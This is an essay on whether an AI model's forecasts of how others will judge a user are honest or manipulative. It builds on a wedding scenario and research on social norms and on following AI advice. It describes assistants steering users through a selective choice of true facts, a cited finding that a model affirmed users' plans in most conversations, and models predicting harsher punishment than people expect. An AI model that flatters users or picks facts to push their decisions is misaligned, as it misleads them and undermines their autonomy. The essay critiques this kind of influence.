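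OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, it also ranks developers' instructions above users' and gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition may protect users from an assistant that annoys them, but it is less likely to protect them from one that keeps them slightly worried, because worried users have a reason to come back and ask again.

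An assistant has to be selective, because no reply can cover every guest and something has to come first, but it can choose what to leave out by asking what matters most to the user's question. Someone could use the fact that selection is unavoidable to defend any selective forecast, as people do to defend "nudges" such as putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to this defence with the example of a man on a packed subway train. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

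### Two truthful replies

Suppose the user has told the assistant everything mentioned so far about the bride, and also that she has given four months' notice, that a colleague has offered to travel in her place, that one university friend has called the trip "typical", and that most of the hundred guests barely know her. The assistant could reply:

> Your friend will probably be hurt. She was upset for weeks when her own brother missed her graduation. One of your university friends is already calling this typical of you. If people hear that a colleague offered to go instead, some will find the trip harder to excuse.

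It could also reply:

> Most of the guests barely know you, so I doubt they'll give it much thought. You've given four months' notice, and your friend told you to take the trip. People who miss an event also tend to overestimate how much everyone else notices.

Every sentence in both replies is true or a reasonable forecast. A user who gets the first may well cancel the trip, and a user who gets the second may go without phoning the bride. If the assistant was only careless about what to include, neither reply is necessarily manipulative, at least on the hidden-influence account. Either reply would be manipulative if the assistant had chosen the facts to bring about the user's decision.

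The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. An assistant could apply this by asking whether its reply would still work if it added a sentence such as "I've left out that she told you to go, because I think you should be at the wedding." The first reply would fail this test. A fair reply would include the bride's likely hurt, her encouragement to go and the guests' indifference. It would also mention the colleague's offer, since the user may not have realised how much that could matter to her friends.

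### What people do when they learn what others think

A forecast of approval can change important decisions. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) that the vast majority of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. About three quarters guessed too low, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The researchers told half of the men the true figure, then let all of them choose between an online gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app.

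Men who had learned the true figure were more willing to give up the gift card to help their wives find work. Months later, these men's wives were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home, by 180% according to J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty. About 6% of them had been to an interview, compared with 1% of the other wives.

This is good evidence that people's beliefs about others' approval affect what they do, because the researchers changed the belief and then observed the behaviour. But the researchers gave the men a count of real opinions, while an assistant usually has only an estimate. A wrong estimate could presumably change behaviour just as much.

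Even accurate information about other people can have the wrong effect. In a field experiment on saving energy, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, told households how much electricity their neighbourhood used on average. Households that had been using less than average started to use more. The Decision Lab's *How Social Norms Messaging Reduced Energy Usage by up to 1.72 kWh/Day* gives the increase as 0.89 kilowatt-hours in the short term and 0.98 in the longer term. (Its text gives these figures per hour, but per day, as in its title, is far more plausible for a household.)

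Other low users got the same information plus a message of approval for using less. Their consumption hardly changed, rising by 0.24 and then 0.1. The researchers' retrospective on the experiment, *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2018), also concludes that the added approval eliminated the harmful effect.

An assistant could cause a similar backfire with a kind forecast. Suppose the user will miss the wedding but plans to visit the bride beforehand and take her out to dinner. If the assistant says that most people who miss a wedding just send a card, the user may decide that a card is enough. The assistant could instead say, "Most people just send a card, but I think she'd love the dinner." This gives the same information without suggesting that the user is overdoing it. The example assumes that hearing what most people do affects how people treat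 their friends somewhat as it affects their electricity use, which the experiment can't show.

### How often people follow an assistant's advice

In the energy and employment studies, the information came from researchers, so they don't measure how much influence an AI model has. The largest trial is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who did reported following its advice. The figure was 77.7% if the model had personal information about them and 73.6% if it didn't. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% reported following it.

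In the control group, which had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice. The 16-point difference between the groups is therefore more informative, but it still relies on self-reports. Some people may have counted advice to do what they were already planning.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured influence more directly. In its experiment, 400 employees in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then saw either a cautious or an aggressive recommendation written by AI. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices, so a 10-point difference in how much to put into a product would typically have led to a difference of just under 4 points. People moved towards the advice but gave more weight to their own first answer.

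Other advice has had no detectable effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another person and £30.40 for those who got no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, although people considered the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

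One reason may be that the AI mostly went along with people. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to people in conversation averaged £36.70. An adviser that adapts this much to users will seldom change their minds, though it may make them surer of what they already think.

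People also seem to notice bad reasoning. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. That offers some protection against a crude warning like "everyone will hate you", but less against selectively chosen true facts, which may look like a very good justification.

None of these studies tested a forecast of how others would judge someone. They suggest that such a forecast would influence many users somewhat, but they don't show whether social disapproval persuades people more than advice about pensions does.

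### Could harsh forecasts change a community?

Even a modest influence could matter if an assistant made the same mistake with millions of users. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, the study in which models predicted punishment where people expected none, raise the possibility of "AI-mediated pluralistic ignorance". The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Models predict more anger and punishment than people would really show.
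2. Many users ask about their own situations and get forecasts that are too harsh.
3. These users come to believe that the people around them are less tolerant than they are.
4. They conform, or keep their opinions and choices to themselves.
5. Everyone else sees the conformity, takes it for agreement, and becomes more cautious too.

Rai and colleagues measured only the first step, and only against what other people expected observers to do. The remaining steps are conjecture, which they present as a risk. The conjecture is plausible, since the Saudi men were already in something like the situation described in the last two steps without AI. Models also tend to make the same errors, so the errors wouldn't cancel out if people used different assistants.

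The second step is the weakest, because assistants are often too kind when users describe their own behaviour. If assistants put kindness before accuracy in ordinary conversations, users might overestimate how tolerant their communities are, and a few would be unpleasantly surprised.

The same influence could also correct mistakes. Suppose 20% of an office's staff would think less of a colleague who turned down a project, but the staff believe 40% would. If they each move their estimate a third of the way towards an assistant's forecast, a forecast of 70% raises it to 50%, while an accurate forecast of 20% lowers it to about 33%.

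Research on rival groups shows that people often make such mistakes and that correcting them works well. In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) described moves by one American political party that would disadvantage the other, such as a law requiring the other party's governor to disclose their taxes. They asked members of the party making the move how much the other party's members would dislike it, and asked the other party's members how much they actually disliked it. Democrats and Republicans both overestimated the dislike. Lees and Cikara found no such error when the move was cooperative.

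Even in conflicts, not every group overestimated the other's objections. In scenarios about men and women, such as opening a single-sex school choir to everyone, women overestimated how much men would object, but men's guesses about women weren't reliably wrong.

Lees and Cikara then told some participants how the other party had really answered. These participants scored about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale of belief that the other party was being deliberately obstructive, and the correction helped most among those who had been most mistaken. A week later the researchers could no longer detect an effect, though too few people took part in the follow-up to rule one out. The Saudi correction still had an effect months later, perhaps because the men could act on it at once by signing their wives up for the app, whereas the Americans had no way to act on what they learned.

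### Unpopular choices

Forecasts of disapproval are hardest to handle when the user may be right and the people around her wrong. A nurse who has found that her ward falsifies its records might ask an assistant how her colleagues will react if she reports it. A man who no longer believes in his family's religion might ask what his parents will think if he leaves it. An honest forecast in either case might be bleak.

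There is a serious argument for withholding the forecast. The nurse already knows that reporting is risky, and a vivid description of colleagues falling silent when she walks in may be what stops her. If assistants discourage every nurse who asks, the records stay false, and no nurse finds out that others on the ward were worried too. The forecast is also likely to be too harsh if the model makes the mistakes that Rai and colleagues found. And because people tend to go along with those around them, disapproval may have too much influence on the man's decision about what he believes.

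But if the assistant withholds the forecast, the nurse may report her colleagues without having kept copies, taken legal advice or considered going to an outside regulator. The man may tell his parents while he still lives in their house and depends on them for his fees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, and failing to offer advice that could help as the opposite vice. An assistant that said nothing to avoid influencing anyone would show that opposite vice.

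Keeping quiet can also be manipulative itself. If the assistant leaves out the likely reaction because it hopes the nurse will report, it is steering her by a means she can't see, and the goodness of the cause doesn't change that. This seems to settle the matter in favour of answering when she asks. What remains is to answer without adding pressure, for example:

> Some of your colleagues will probably be angry, and a few may avoid you for a while. Others may be relieved and not say so, though I can't tell how many. Being unpopular for this wouldn't mean you were wrong to do it. Before you decide, it would help to find out what protection you'd have and who outside the ward you could report to.

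The reply separates what colleagues will feel from what they will say, because private support can be invisible, as it was among the Saudi men. It judges only whether unpopularity would prove her wrong, and leaves the decision to her. If she had asked only how to file a report, the assistant should still have mentioned the risk of retaliation, because she might need to prepare for it, but it would have had much less reason to tell her that people might stop inviting her to lunch.

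### When the user wants to manage the audience

The user can also manipulate somebody else with a forecast. Suppose the work trip is really a holiday, and she asks, "Which excuse is my friend most likely to believe?"

Wanting to make a good impression isn't manipulative in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a date or an interview, which few people would call manipulation even though it tells the other person little about what someone is normally like. A user who asks whether to break the news by phone or in a letter, or which wording would hurt least, is using a forecast out of consideration for her friend.

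Strudler's suggestion helps here too, this time with the friend as the person being influenced. If the bride found out that the user had asked how to tell her gently, she would probably be touched, and the phone call would go just as well. But an excuse would stop working if she learned that the user had asked which one she would fall for. So would mentioning her insecurities, if she learned that the user had asked which ones would make her too afraid to complain.

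The test has exceptions. A surprise party also depends on the guest of honour not knowing about it, and nobody minds. An assistant should help a woman who asks what she could tell a violent partner so that she can leave the house safely, even though she needs him to believe it. Most philosophers accept that manipulation can be justified when the alternative is bad enough.

A holiday isn't that sort of reason. The assistant can decline to rank the excuses and still give the user a forecast she needs: "She might believe you at first, but you have a lot of friends in common and there will be photos. I think she'd forgive a holiday sooner than she'd forgive finding out that you lied about it." It should say this only if it believes it. If it exaggerated the user's risk of being caught to keep her honest, it would be manipulating her for the bride's sake.
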